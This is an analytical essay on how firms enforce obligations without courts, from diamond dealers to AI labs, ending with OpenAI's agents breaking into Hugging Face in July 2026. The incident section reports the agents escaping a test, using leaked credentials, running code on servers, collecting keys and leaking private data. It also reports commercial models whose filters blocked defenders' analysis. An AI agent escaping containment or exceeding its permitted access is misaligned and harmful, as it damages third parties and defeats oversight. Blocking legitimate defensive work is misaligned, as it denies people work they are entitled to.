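Bernstein describes each dealer as posting a "reputation bond". Its value is the profit on future deals that he would lose if he broke his word, in today's money, minus whatever he could make up by trading elsewhere. This idea gives a rough ceiling on what a group can make a member pay without a court. A firm that cares only about money will pay restitution R if

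R ≤ q × V × d/(1 − d)

Here V is the yearly profit that the firm earns from dealing with the group and could not earn elsewhere. The discount factor, d, is what a dollar next year is worth to the firm today, so a d of 0.9 means 90 cents. The chance that the firm's partners learn of a refusal to pay and withdraw is q. If they withdraw, the firm loses V next year, which is worth dV today, then V the year after, worth d²V, and so on. These losses add up to V × d/(1 − d), and multiplying by q gives the expected loss.

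Suppose V is $10 million and d is 0.9, so d/(1 − d) is 9. If partners are certain to find out and withdraw, the firm will pay up to $90 million. If the chance of that is one in two, it will pay up to $45 million. If V is zero, it will pay nothing, however widely the news spreads.

The formula does not include the size of the harm, so the ceiling stays the same even if an agent does $300 million of damage, and a lab facing a claim of that size would do better to refuse. On these invented figures, even the $100 million of computing power that Delangue requested would be too much. However, R is the cost to the lab, and a lab can probably supply computing power for less than its market price.

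Repeated incidents lower the ceiling on what a firm will pay, because a firm that stays in the group can expect to pay again. Suppose each incident costs it $40 million, with V still at $10 million, d at 0.9 and q at 1. If the firm expects one incident every ten years, it loses an average of $4 million a year in restitution and keeps $6 million. That income is worth $54 million today, so the firm will pay the $40 million it owes. If it expects an incident every five years, it keeps only $2 million a year, worth $18 million today, and will refuse to pay. Informal enforcement can therefore work when accidents are rare but fail when accidents of the same size become frequent.

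The New York club's rules raised both V and q. Membership raised V by giving dealers access to stones and buyers. Posting a defaulter's picture made it almost certain that other dealers would find out. *Stateless Commerce* reports that dealers were expected to boycott both a defaulter and anyone who kept trading with him, so they were also likely to act on the news.

The threat of losing future business is weakest for a dealer near retirement, who has few deals left to make. Family ties helped with this problem. Richman, in *Community Enforcement of Informal Contracts*, argues that dealers who pass on their reputation to their children have a reason to stay honest through their last transaction. An AI lab may have a similar reason because it has a share price to protect and staff who may want to work elsewhere. That reason may not be enough if the lab is close to failure or thinks that winning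 a race this year matters more than anything its partners could do later.

### Why strangers join in

In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (1990), Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast proposed an explanation for why a dealer who has lost nothing would turn away profitable business to punish someone who cheated another person. Their mathematical model was inspired by the medieval fairs of Champagne, where merchants from distant cities might meet only once.

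In the model, a merchant can pay a private judge before each trade to find out whether the other party has an unpaid judgment against him. A merchant who is then cheated can complain to the judge, who may award damages but cannot force anyone to pay and only records who has not. Merchants have a reason to pay for the search because the judge hears complaints only from those who did. They also have a reason to avoid a defaulter, even if they feel no loyalty to his earlier victim, because someone who has already lost his good name has no reason to trade honestly. An offender will pay the damages as long as they are worth less to him than his future trade, which is the inequality above with q close to 1.

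This proves that such a system could work, but not that it kept order at the Champagne fairs. In a 2012 article, the historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued that public authorities were essential to enforcing contracts there.

Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) examines how much members of a group need to know about one another. If each member knows only how his own partners have treated him, a victim can still retaliate by cheating whomever he meets next. Those people do the same, and soon nobody trusts anybody. Fear of this collapse can keep a group honest, but one mistake may start it, and most of the people who suffer have done nothing wrong.

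Kandori shows that a little more information allows a much better arrangement, in which each member carries a label showing whether he is in good standing. Partners may treat a member in bad standing harshly for a fixed time without losing their own good standing, and he regains his if he accepts the punishment. This can sustain cooperation in a group of any size. A defaulter's picture in the clubroom served as such a label, and the club sometimes readmitted bankrupt members who had arranged to repay all their debts.

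Labels are useful only if people agree on who deserves one. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) treats legal order as a coordination problem among people who must enforce the rules themselves. Someone who shuns an offender alone loses business and achieves little, so each person needs to expect others to condemn the same conduct. AI firms might well disagree about whether a lab was careless when its agent escaped from an isolated test, but they would find it much easier to agree on whether the lab had paid what a tribunal ordered. Much of a tribunal's value comes from giving firms this easier question to judge, even when it has no power to collect the money.

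### The dispute over the Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century, are the best-known and most disputed historical example of this kind of enforcement. Many of their letters survived in a synagogue storeroom in Cairo. The traders relied on representatives in distant ports to sell their goods, and a dishonest representative could keep some of the money and blame a poor market.

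In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993), the economist Avner Greif argued that the Maghribis prevented cheating by acting as a coalition. Members hired one another and refused to hire anyone who had cheated any member. A representative who cheated one merchant therefore risked losing all his future work within the group. A known cheat could expect no such work, so he had less to lose by cheating again, which gave each merchant a selfish reason to avoid him.

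In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012), Edwards and Ogilvie re-examined the documents and found that none of the cases Greif had cited showed a coalition at work. In their reading, the Maghribis used courts to enforce commercial agreements, relied on personal trust within small circles of associates, and went into business with outsiders.

Greif replied the same year in *The Maghribi Traders: A Reappraisal?* that many of the legal actions they cited had nothing to do with long-distance trade. He accused them of omitting and misquoting evidence, and maintained that courts played only a marginal part in controlling representatives overseas.

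Both sides accept that the traders cared about reputation and sometimes went to court. They disagree about which kept representatives honest, and this is hard to settle from the surviving papers. A merchant might never mention the courts in his letters because he did not need them, or because everyone already knew they were there. The Maghribi case is therefore weak evidence that reputation can protect trade without courts. The New York club is not strong evidence either, since its members could rely on state courts to uphold their arbitration agreement.

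### How the system weakened

The club's power to expel members was already weakening when Bernstein wrote. In the early 1980s a dealer named Martin Rapaport published a list of diamond prices, which helped buyers tell whether they were paying too much. The club expelled him, officially for insulting the trade in the press, though Bernstein says the real reason was the list. It also sued him for price-fixing and asked a Jewish court to bar him from the community until he stopped publishing. The publicity led the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the club for restricting competition. The commission later dropped the case, and Rapaport regained his membership in a settlement.

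The club had used a penalty meant for defaulters against a man who paid his debts, and other dealers had no reason of their own to shun him. His list became an established part of the trade, and he later became one of the club's arbitrators. But the club had become more cautious. It now waited for a court to uphold a ruling before it expelled anyone, and lawyers, once uncommon at its hearings, became normal. *Commerce Without Law* (Gulati and Weidemaier, 2017) lists capture by insiders and hostility to outsiders among the weaknesses that Richman finds in close ethnic and religious networks.

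The decline went much further in the following decades. *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (Richman 2017) describes an industry in which merchants' trust in one another has eroded, and with it their confidence in the industry's arbitration. Richman's earlier *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation* had identified several pressures on the trade. Low-wage workers in India had displaced better-paid ones in the West, consumers wanted to know more about a secretive business, and De Beers had begun to bypass the dealers and sell directly to the public.

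De Beers also lost control of supply. Its share of the world's uncut diamonds fell from more than 80% to about 35% in 20 years, according to IDEX Online. When it dominated the market, the cartel had monitored its chosen dealers and given better stones to those who followed its rules. It had also pushed dealers in new trading centres to set up bourses and accept arbitration in return for a steady supply. Gulati and Weidemaier ask how far private enforcement depends on such a monopolist. If it depends heavily on one, the diamond trade is a poor example of order among equals.

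Good standing in the trade was worth less, too. Reuters' *Uncertain future for global diamond trade as profits vanish* reported that low profits were making it harder for manufacturers to finance purchases and that banks were lending less or leaving the business. *Apocalypse Now?*, an article in the jewellery trade magazine JCK, described a summer in which defaults multiplied in India. The inequality predicts such defaults when V falls, since dealers who expect little future profit have less reason to pay what they owe.

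Diamond traders probably became less close-knit, in Ellickson's sense, before profits fell, and the falling profits then made the damage to trust much worse. Around 1990, when De Beers still dominated supply, the president of the World Federation was already worried about trust breaking down and dealers insisting on their "rights". By then the trade had spread well beyond its old centres, and dealers increasingly did business with people they did not know. *Stateless Commerce* also connects the later loss of trust with globalisation and more impersonal dealing. The tribunal seems to have suffered from the loss of trust more than it caused it. The evidence that trust was weakening as early as 1990 is thin, because it rests largely on the worries of one official.

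A few dishonest dealers may have been enough to weaken the system. Benham, summarising Richman for the Independent Institute, writes that it will unravel if even a tiny percentage of traders defect.

The trade responded by adopting some practices from outside it. Industry groups began to name offending companies publicly, which JCK noted they had traditionally been reluctant to do. Israel's diamond exchange appointed a retired judge to hear larger disputes, partly to raise the legal system's confidence in its arbitration (National Jeweler, *Retired judge now to settle disputes at diamond exchange*). JCK reported that Ernest Blom, a president of the World Federation who had often championed its arbitration, later fought the federation over that process and won in an Antwerp court. De Beers did more of the work itself, from mining to retail, so that it had less need to trust others.

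### What a lab would need to copy

Membership in a club of AI firms would be worth keeping only if the club controlled something members could not get elsewhere, such as computing power, access to important customers or early warnings about security flaws. When Richman asked a poor man carrying millions of dollars' worth of untraceable stones on New York's diamond street why he did not take them and leave, the man replied, "Where would I go?" A large AI lab that lost the goodwill of a few smaller companies would have many other companies to work with. The companies that sell chips and cloud computing come closest to the position De Beers once held, but some of them have invested in the labs they would have to discipline.

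The club would also need a tribunal whose authority members had accepted before any dispute arose, since a lab that has just caused expensive damage has little reason to agree to one. Its arbitrators would need the technical knowledge to read an agent's records and the power to demand them. Proposals for an AI tribunal appeared in late 2026. Its procedure could follow the diamond club's rules or another model. *Stateless Commerce* contrasts the Jewish dealers, who rely on legal codes and authority, with the Jains, a religious minority from India who now handle much of the trade and rely more on consensus and rehabilitation. Otto (2026) cites experiments in many countries that found large differences in how people cooperate, mostly explained by cultural background, so a tribunal designed by American labs might not suit Chinese ones.

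Expulsion is the hardest part to copy because competitors who agree not to deal with another firm may be breaking competition law. In *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms*, Richman writes that such boycotts have traditionally been illegal, yet merchants often need them to punish wrongdoers. According to Foer's *An Essay on Diamonds, Trust, and Antitrust* (2019), Richman wants courts to judge certain boycotts under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition instead of condemning them automatically.

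Even under that more lenient test, a few leading labs that cut off a rival would have to convince a judge that they were punishing it for an unpaid debt and not for its success. They would have a better chance if an independent tribunal had already ruled against the rival and published its reasons. The New York club had no published reasons when it expelled Rapaport, and his price list gave its members an obvious motive to expel him.

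## 2000 to 2025: how technology firms dealt with one another before the agent incidents

Technology firms settled many disputes among themselves, though they had no equivalent of the diamond dealers' club, with its elected arbitrators and its pictures of defaulters. They ended patent disputes by threatening to sue each other, got security flaws fixed by threatening to publish them, and avoided recruiting each other's engineers because the other firm's chief executive would complain.

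### Patents and the fear of a countersuit

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years from the application. A smartphone relies on thousands of inventions, so large phone makers probably all infringe some of one another's patents. Many firms dealt with this by signing cross-licences, contracts in which each lets the other use its patents. Google and Samsung signed one in January 2014 that also covered patents they would file over the next ten years.

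Two firms may refrain from suing each other over patents even without a licence. Suppose, for illustration, that each could win $200 million from the other, and a full legal fight would cost each of them $50 million. If one sues, the other sues back, the awards cancel out and both lose $50 million. But if the second firm's patents could win only $20 million, the first would come out $130 million ahead and the second would lose $230 million. The weaker firm should then buy a licence, for between $130 million and $230 million, to avoid the fight.

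Some firms, which critics call patent trolls, own patents but make no products, so their targets have nothing to countersue over. These firms sued manufacturers freely. This suggests manufacturers held back from suing each other more because they feared a countersuit than because they thought suing was wrong.

Fear did not always prevent lawsuits. Motorola sued Apple over phone patents in 2010, and Apple countersued (Latin Post, 2014). Google, whose Android software ran on Motorola's phones, then bought Motorola's phone business for $12.5 billion, gaining about 17,000 patents and taking over the lawsuits. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Google enforced patents more actively afterwards. The two sides eventually had more than a dozen suits in several countries (MacRumors, *Apple and Google/Motorola Agree to Settle Patent Litigation*, 2014).

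Apple and Motorola both had large patent collections in 2010 and sued each other anyway, perhaps because neither knew what its patents were worth in court. They found out slowly, as their main American case moved through the courts. The federal judge Richard Posner dismissed it in 2012 because neither side could prove damages or justify an injunction, and an appeals court revived much of it in April 2014. Three weeks later, Apple and Google, which had bought Motorola, announced that they would dismiss all the lawsuits directly between them. *Apple and Google make peace in their long running patent fight* (Kopytoff, 2014) quotes their joint statement.

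Levine (2014) reported in *Apple, Google Settle Smartphone Patent Litigation* that Apple and Google did not license their patents to each other. They dropped the suits "without prejudice", which means that either could later file the same claims, and each paid its own costs. Apple continued to sue other companies.

Apple and Google settled their disputes after four years of learning what the courts would and would not give them, whereas the ranchers of Shasta County settled theirs without knowing the law. The threat of a lawsuit between Apple and Google remained afterwards. Two leading AI labs might keep the peace as Apple and Google did, since each runs agents that could harm the other. A small company that cannot afford a long lawsuit would have to accept whatever terms a lab offered.

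### Software flaws and the 90-day deadline

Someone who finds a security flaw in another company's software can report it privately to that company, the vendor. The vendor can then fix the flaw before criminals learn of it, but without pressure it may leave the report unanswered for months. Publishing the flaw at once puts pressure on the vendor but also tells attackers how to use it. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it after a deadline, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a 45-day deadline. Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days.

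Publication is a form of self-help that needs neither a court nor the vendor's agreement. In Shasta County, gossip failed against Frank Ellis, a large rancher, because he did not care what his neighbours thought. A vendor may not care what Google thinks either, but it cares if its customers learn that it left them exposed for three months. Publication also puts those customers at risk, since attackers can read the details too.

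Vendors objected at first. In the winter of 2014 to 2015, Project Zero published flaws in Microsoft and Apple software when the deadline passed. Microsoft had asked Google to withhold one flaw for two more days, until Microsoft's monthly release of fixes, and complained publicly when Google refused. In February 2015 Google began allowing such delays. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) describes a new 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a fix, and deadlines that no longer fell on weekends or public holidays.

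When it announced the change, Google (2015) also published figures on compliance. Vendors had by then fixed 154 of the flaws that Project Zero had reported, 85% of them within 90 days. Of the 73 flaws reported and fixed after 1 October 2014, vendors fixed 95% within 90 days. The second figure is probably too high, because Project Zero had reported many of the flaws from this period less than 90 days earlier, so vendors could not yet have fixed them late.

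AskWoody's *Google Project Zero* gives later figures for a longer period, about four and a half years. Of 1,434 flaws, vendors fixed 1,224 within 90 days and another 174 within the grace period, so 97.5% were fixed on time. Vendors missed the deadline for the other 36. The share fixed within 90 days was still only 85%, the same as in early 2015, so nearly all the improvement came from the extra fortnight. Vendors may have used the fortnight simply because they had it. Either way, this small concession turned most breaches of the rule into compliance and ended much of the quarrel. The count is Project Zero's own, and Google has an interest in showing that its policy works.

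Project Zero kept adjusting the rule. Willis (2020) set out a policy of waiting the full 90 days by default, even when the vendor fixed a flaw early. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* instead sets publication of the details for 30 days after a fix that meets the deadline, so that users have time to install it. A flaw fixed on day 47 becomes public on day 77, and one fixed on day 83 becomes public on day 113. If the vendor misses the deadline without earning a grace period, Project Zero publishes the details without the 30-day delay.

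The custom became routine partly because anyone can check whether a vendor met a date without having to decide whether it was careless, just as diamond dealers only had to know whether a man had paid an arbitration award. Google also applied one published deadline to all vendors, and was able to keep doing so when a company as large as Microsoft objected. Independent researchers were in a weaker position because vendors sometimes threatened them with lawsuits or prosecution. In 2022 the US Justice Department gave the custom some state support by telling its prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for security research done in good faith.

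OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face in July 2026 resembled coordinated disclosure in that one company told another about a weakness and the public heard later. But someone who reports a flaw has normally harmed nobody, and coordinated disclosure has no rule on compensation. Project Zero can also punish a silent vendor by publishing the flaw, because it knows about it. When an agent breaks into a company, the lab that runs it may be the only one that knows whose agent it was, and publishing that would mean publishing evidence against itself.

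### The agreements not to recruit

Recruiters at technology companies often telephone or email engineers at other companies who have not applied for a job, a practice called cold calling. It helps engineers move to better-paid work and shows those who stay what they could earn elsewhere. In the 2000s, several of the largest companies in Silicon Valley agreed to stop cold calling one another's engineers.

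The Justice Department's complaint, printed in the Federal Register (2010), challenged five agreements against cold-calling employees, each between two companies. Apple had agreements with Google, Adobe and Pixar, and Google had another with Intel, according to Search Engine Land's *Let The Cold Calling Begin*. The fifth stopped Google from approaching employees of the software company Intuit. The companies put each other on "do not call" lists. The agreements covered all kinds of employees, including those with no role in any joint project.

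Emails released in later litigation showed how the companies enforced their agreements not to recruit from one another. In 2007 Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, complained to Eric Schmidt, who ran Google and sat on Apple's board, that a Google recruiter had approached an Apple engineer. Google's head of recruiting replied that the recruiter would be fired within the hour. The same year Jobs proposed to Edward Colligan, the head of the phone maker Palm, that their companies stop hiring each other's staff. He hinted at patent suits if Palm refused, using the same threat that deterred companies from suing each other over patents. Colligan refused and told Jobs the plan was probably illegal.

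The arrangement settled disputes between firms very well. One chief executive could complain to another and get a remedy the same day, without lawyers. Google later said it had decided in 2005 not to cold-call employees at a few partner companies so as to keep a good working relationship with those companies. That may well be true, since the manufacturers Macaulay studied stayed out of court for much the same reason. But the engineers who lost job offers had no part in the arrangement, and most did not know about it, so they could not object.

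The US government sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar on 24 September 2010 and settled with them the same day. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2010) says the department sued to remedy violations of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law. The companies admitted no wrongdoing but accepted a five-year ban on agreements not to recruit one another's employees. The settlement included no fine and no compensation for employees.

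The employees then brought their own lawsuit. In 2014 Judge Lucy Koh rejected a settlement of $324.5 million as too low. In 2015, ten years after Google adopted its policy, she approved one of $415 million from Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe. About 64,000 people were eligible, so the settlement came to roughly $6,500 each before lawyers' fees. An expert for the employees had estimated their lost pay at about $3 billion, a figure the companies disputed. By that estimate, the settlement covered about 14% of the lost pay.

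The case is the clearest example in this industry of a norm that served firms at the expense of outsiders. It also shows how outsiders can get a remedy through the courts. Engineers could not punish the companies by damaging their reputations while the conduct was secret, and the companies' emails became public only because a court could order their disclosure.

### What the labs had built by the end of 2025

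OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards
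- threats, meaning attempts by others to break into models or manipulate them
- "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

An agent's break-in at another company fits these categories badly. The second covers attacks on a lab's models, not attacks by them. A lab whose agent escaped from a test could use the third to warn the other five members that its model was capable of escaping, but that would not notify a victim. Hugging Face was not a member. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, neither was any other startup or smaller company.

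The Frontier Model Forum's published descriptions mention no duty to notify or compensate a firm harmed by a member's agent. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what members may do with the information they receive, such as improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents, but the list does not include claiming compensation. A member that learned through the Forum that another member's agent had harmed it might therefore not be free to use that information against the other member.

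The Forum keeps information sharing separate from blame because, according to the same document, companies will share less if they fear that what they reveal will lead to legal liability, penalties or a loss of competitive advantage. This concern is sensible if the aim is to learn from mistakes. But a victim who wants compensation needs the facts that could make the lab liable, so one arrangement is unlikely to serve both purposes.

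It is also hard to tell how well the agreement has worked. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members shared jailbreak collections and safety protocols and that this helped them improve security, but it gives no figures like those of Project Zero. Members share voluntarily, and the Forum has not described any penalty for a member that keeps an embarrassing incident to itself. According to the update, the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced AI.

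The labs had also made promises to governments. In July 2023 seven companies told the White House that they would test their models before release, share information about risks and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. The tests were to cover hacking and tool use, among other things. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their plans for handling severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks below limits they set themselves. Neither set of promises required a company to notify or pay a firm that its model had harmed. Bad publicity was the main penalty for breaking them, though US regulators could also act against a company that deceived its customers.

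In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their findings. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees the restriction to released models as a possible shortcoming. The tests also leave a gap on harm by agents, because testing a rival's finished model reveals little about how securely the rival contains its models during its own experiments.

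### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the law that ended the no-poaching agreements, also limits how far labs can cooperate on safety. It bans agreements in restraint of trade. Under the per se rule, courts condemn some kinds of agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output, without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, the more lenient test that Richman wants for certain boycotts by merchants.

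Felstead applies these rules to AI labs and thinks courts would probably uphold most of their safety cooperation. A joint pause in development is the hardest case, and whether courts would uphold it depends on how the labs arrange it.

| What competing labs might do | Likely position under US law | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Share reports of flaws and incidents | Probably lawful | It need not affect prices or output |
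| Test each other's models | Probably lawful | Courts would weigh the benefits of joint research |
| Exchange future prices or release dates | Risky | It helps rivals coordinate |
| Pause development, each by its own decision | Probably lawful | There is no agreement |
| Each promise an auditor to pause if any lab's model fails a test | Uncertain | One lab's failure limits another's output, but the auditor is independent |
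| Sign an agreement to pause together | Very risky | It limits output, so the per se rule may apply |
| Pause because a law requires it | Lawful | The labs are obeying the law |

Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law when competitors agree not to compete. A society of professional engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public.

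Two statutes give some protection from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research projects. Participants who notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss, instead of the triple damages antitrust claimants can normally recover. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product. It also protects people who make or carry out a contract, and engineers at two labs who want to discuss a new flaw the same day will not have one.

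The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is more relevant to agents. It exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange signs of a cyber threat or help each other prevent, investigate or limit one. The exemption would probably cover records of a break-in and technical help afterwards, which are in-kind remedies of the sort Delangue requested. But it is temporary. Congress had extended the law's protections to 11 December 2026, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that banks, utilities and other industries wanted them to last until 2035.

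Uncertainty about antitrust law may deter labs even from lawful cooperation. In December 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 the FTC, one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, was still asking for views on a replacement. Labs' response to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on their models' outputs, shows the effect. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three labs were sharing information to detect distillation. But the Forum's director later testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter it. Just Security's article, which quotes this testimony, argues for a bill that would protect cooperation on AI security, including some joint delays. Its authors advised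 the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral. Companies may also sometimes cite antitrust law when they do not want to cooperate.

Officials have been wary of giving the labs more freedom. In September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for standards that reduced competition.

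This dispute mostly concerns joint delays, which labs do not need in order to help a victim. A lab can decide alone to notify any company its agent harms and to pay for the damage, and such a decision is not an agreement under section 1. Fear of antitrust law therefore cannot explain why the labs' arrangements included no such duty. Competing labs would take a much greater legal risk by agreeing on a maximum that each would pay, since they would be fixing terms for their victims as the no-poaching companies did for their engineers.

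## July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, which asks for help and not damages

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, neither company had a rule to follow because the agreements among the labs did not cover such a case. The two companies worked out a response over about six weeks, much of it in public.

### From the break-in to the admission

After escaping from their test, the agents got into Hugging Face by using login credentials that its users had left on the public internet and exploiting further flaws in its systems. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the worst of the damage to 11–13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and keys to its internal systems, read a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one.

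Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut the agents out and announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets that other companies build on, but was still checking whether the agents had reached customer or partner data. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement and did not know whose AI model was behind it.

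At first, OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert warned OpenAI's staff of unusual activity on the company's own network. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with another company, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and it told OpenAI that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its models were probably responsible, and it told the public on 21 July.

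The admission came quickly, but it is weaker evidence of a norm than it looks. Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server and law enforcement had a report of the attack, so OpenAI could not count on staying anonymous. A lab whose agents left no such clue could keep quiet much more easily, and the July case does not show whether that lab would come forward.

OpenAI also presented the news to its own advantage. Its announcement credited its security team with discovering the activity, although the team had noticed only what the agents were doing inside OpenAI, about a week after they broke into Hugging Face. The announcement also described the break-in as a display of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called the announcement public relations first and an admission of fault second.

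### What OpenAI offered and what Delangue asked for

In its announcement, OpenAI offered to investigate jointly with Hugging Face, publish what it learned, and let Hugging Face's security team use its models for defence. The last offer met a need, because the commercial AI models Hugging Face first tried to use to analyse the attack had blocked the work. Their safety filters could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run on their own computers.

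The announcement also included a statement from Clément Delangue thanking OpenAI for its collaboration. Four days later, on 25 July, he posted two requests on the social network X, having met OpenAI executives, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He asked for the $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, and for OpenAI to publish the agents' full traces so that researchers could study them. OpenAI had already promised to share its findings, but those would be the company's own explanation of events. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* points out that traces are a more direct record of how the models interpreted their task and changed tactics.

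Delangue gave up some of his bargaining power by thanking OpenAI first. A victim's public thanks are valuable to a company under criticism, and he could not easily take them back.

Delangue also treated the break-in as a problem for the whole field more than as one company's fault, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He had asked only for a grant to defenders everywhere. The same article mentions security researchers who blamed human error, specifically a badly configured test environment. If the researchers are right, the case for the grant is weaker, but the case for OpenAI compensating Hugging Face is stronger.

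OpenAI had agreed to neither request when Constantin reported on them on 27 July. On 31 July, in the interview Novak quotes, Delangue said the two companies were having "good conversations". On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and its outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs. OpenAI had given the reviewers about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the models' written reasoning (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but had not given the public the full records. OpenAI's summary from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), sets out the company's response and mentions no grant of computing power, though the companies may have agreed on one later or in private.

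| Remedy | Whose idea | Status on 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint investigation | OpenAI | Carried out; OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's technical account |
| Use of OpenAI's models for defence | OpenAI | Granted in July |
| Review by outside researchers | OpenAI | 91-page report published |
| Technical report by OpenAI | OpenAI | 37-page report published |
| Public release of the agents' full traces | Delangue | Not granted; reviewers saw about 1,300 transcripts |
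| $100 million of computing power for defenders | Delangue | No grant announced |

OpenAI therefore delivered everything it had itself proposed, but at most part of what Delangue had asked for. His request for the traces may have helped prompt the outside review, since OpenAI announced the review four days later, on 29 July.

### What Hugging Face could use

Delangue told CNN that Hugging Face might lack both the will and the resources to sue, but its resources were probably less scarce than "tiny startup" suggests. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company was close to profitable, with revenue of roughly $150 million a year. Delangue had asked for computing power worth about eight months of that revenue. A company of this size can hire lawyers, but years of litigation against a much larger opponent would still be a heavy burden, so the lack of will may have mattered as much as the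 lack of money.

Hugging Face had a cheaper option in publicity, and on 27 July it published a detailed technical account of the attack, 23 pages long in print. OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own announcement the next day, and the comparison made it look worse. AI executives had already been demanding more detail, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI had responded by promising a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, and Forlini thought its handling of the affair was likely to affect the price.

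Publicity works well for getting information out of a company, which can answer complaints about secrecy by being more open, but less well for getting money. After two OpenAI employees described the break-in at a security conference on 5 August, many people praised the company's candour. From then on, OpenAI probably had little to fear from leaving the request for computing power unanswered.

Hugging Face could also use its position as a hub. The chipmaker Nvidia puts its users at more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies, who share over 3 million models there. OpenAI was a customer, and a diamond club would have suspended the offender. But Hugging Face attracts users because it is open to everyone, and excluding one company over a dispute might make others worry about their own access. Within days of Delangue's requests, Nvidia announced an alliance on AI security that included Hugging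 Face but not OpenAI. The alliance was not a boycott, though, and its members could still do business with OpenAI.

The remaining possibility was a lawsuit. OpenAI seems to have taken the legal risk seriously, since its technical report lists outside lawyers, and experts hired to assist them, among the main participants in its response. Delangue hinted at a lawsuit without threatening one. Just after telling CNN about the good conversations, he said everyone had to remember the attack was a crime. The ranchers of Shasta County rarely talked to one another like this. The dispute took place in the shadow of the law, though neither side could be sure what the law was. A public interest group sued in September, but this gives Hugging Face little extra bargaining power because Hugging Face cannot offer to drop the suit.

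### How dependence affects the payment

The inequality for diamond dealers gave the most a firm would pay to keep its place in a group. The amount the firm pays a particular victim also depends on how much that victim would lose by falling out with the firm.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a victim who sues a lab has a 40% chance of winning $50 million, and that the lawsuit costs each side $5 million. The victim then expects to gain $15 million, and the lab expects to lose $25 million. Suppose also that a lawsuit would end all other business between them, while a settlement would let it continue.

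The victim will settle for any amount that leaves it better off than suing, which means anything above $15 million minus the value to the victim of the business it would keep. The lab will pay up to $25 million plus the value of that business to the lab. If the two are equally good at bargaining, they might settle halfway between these limits.

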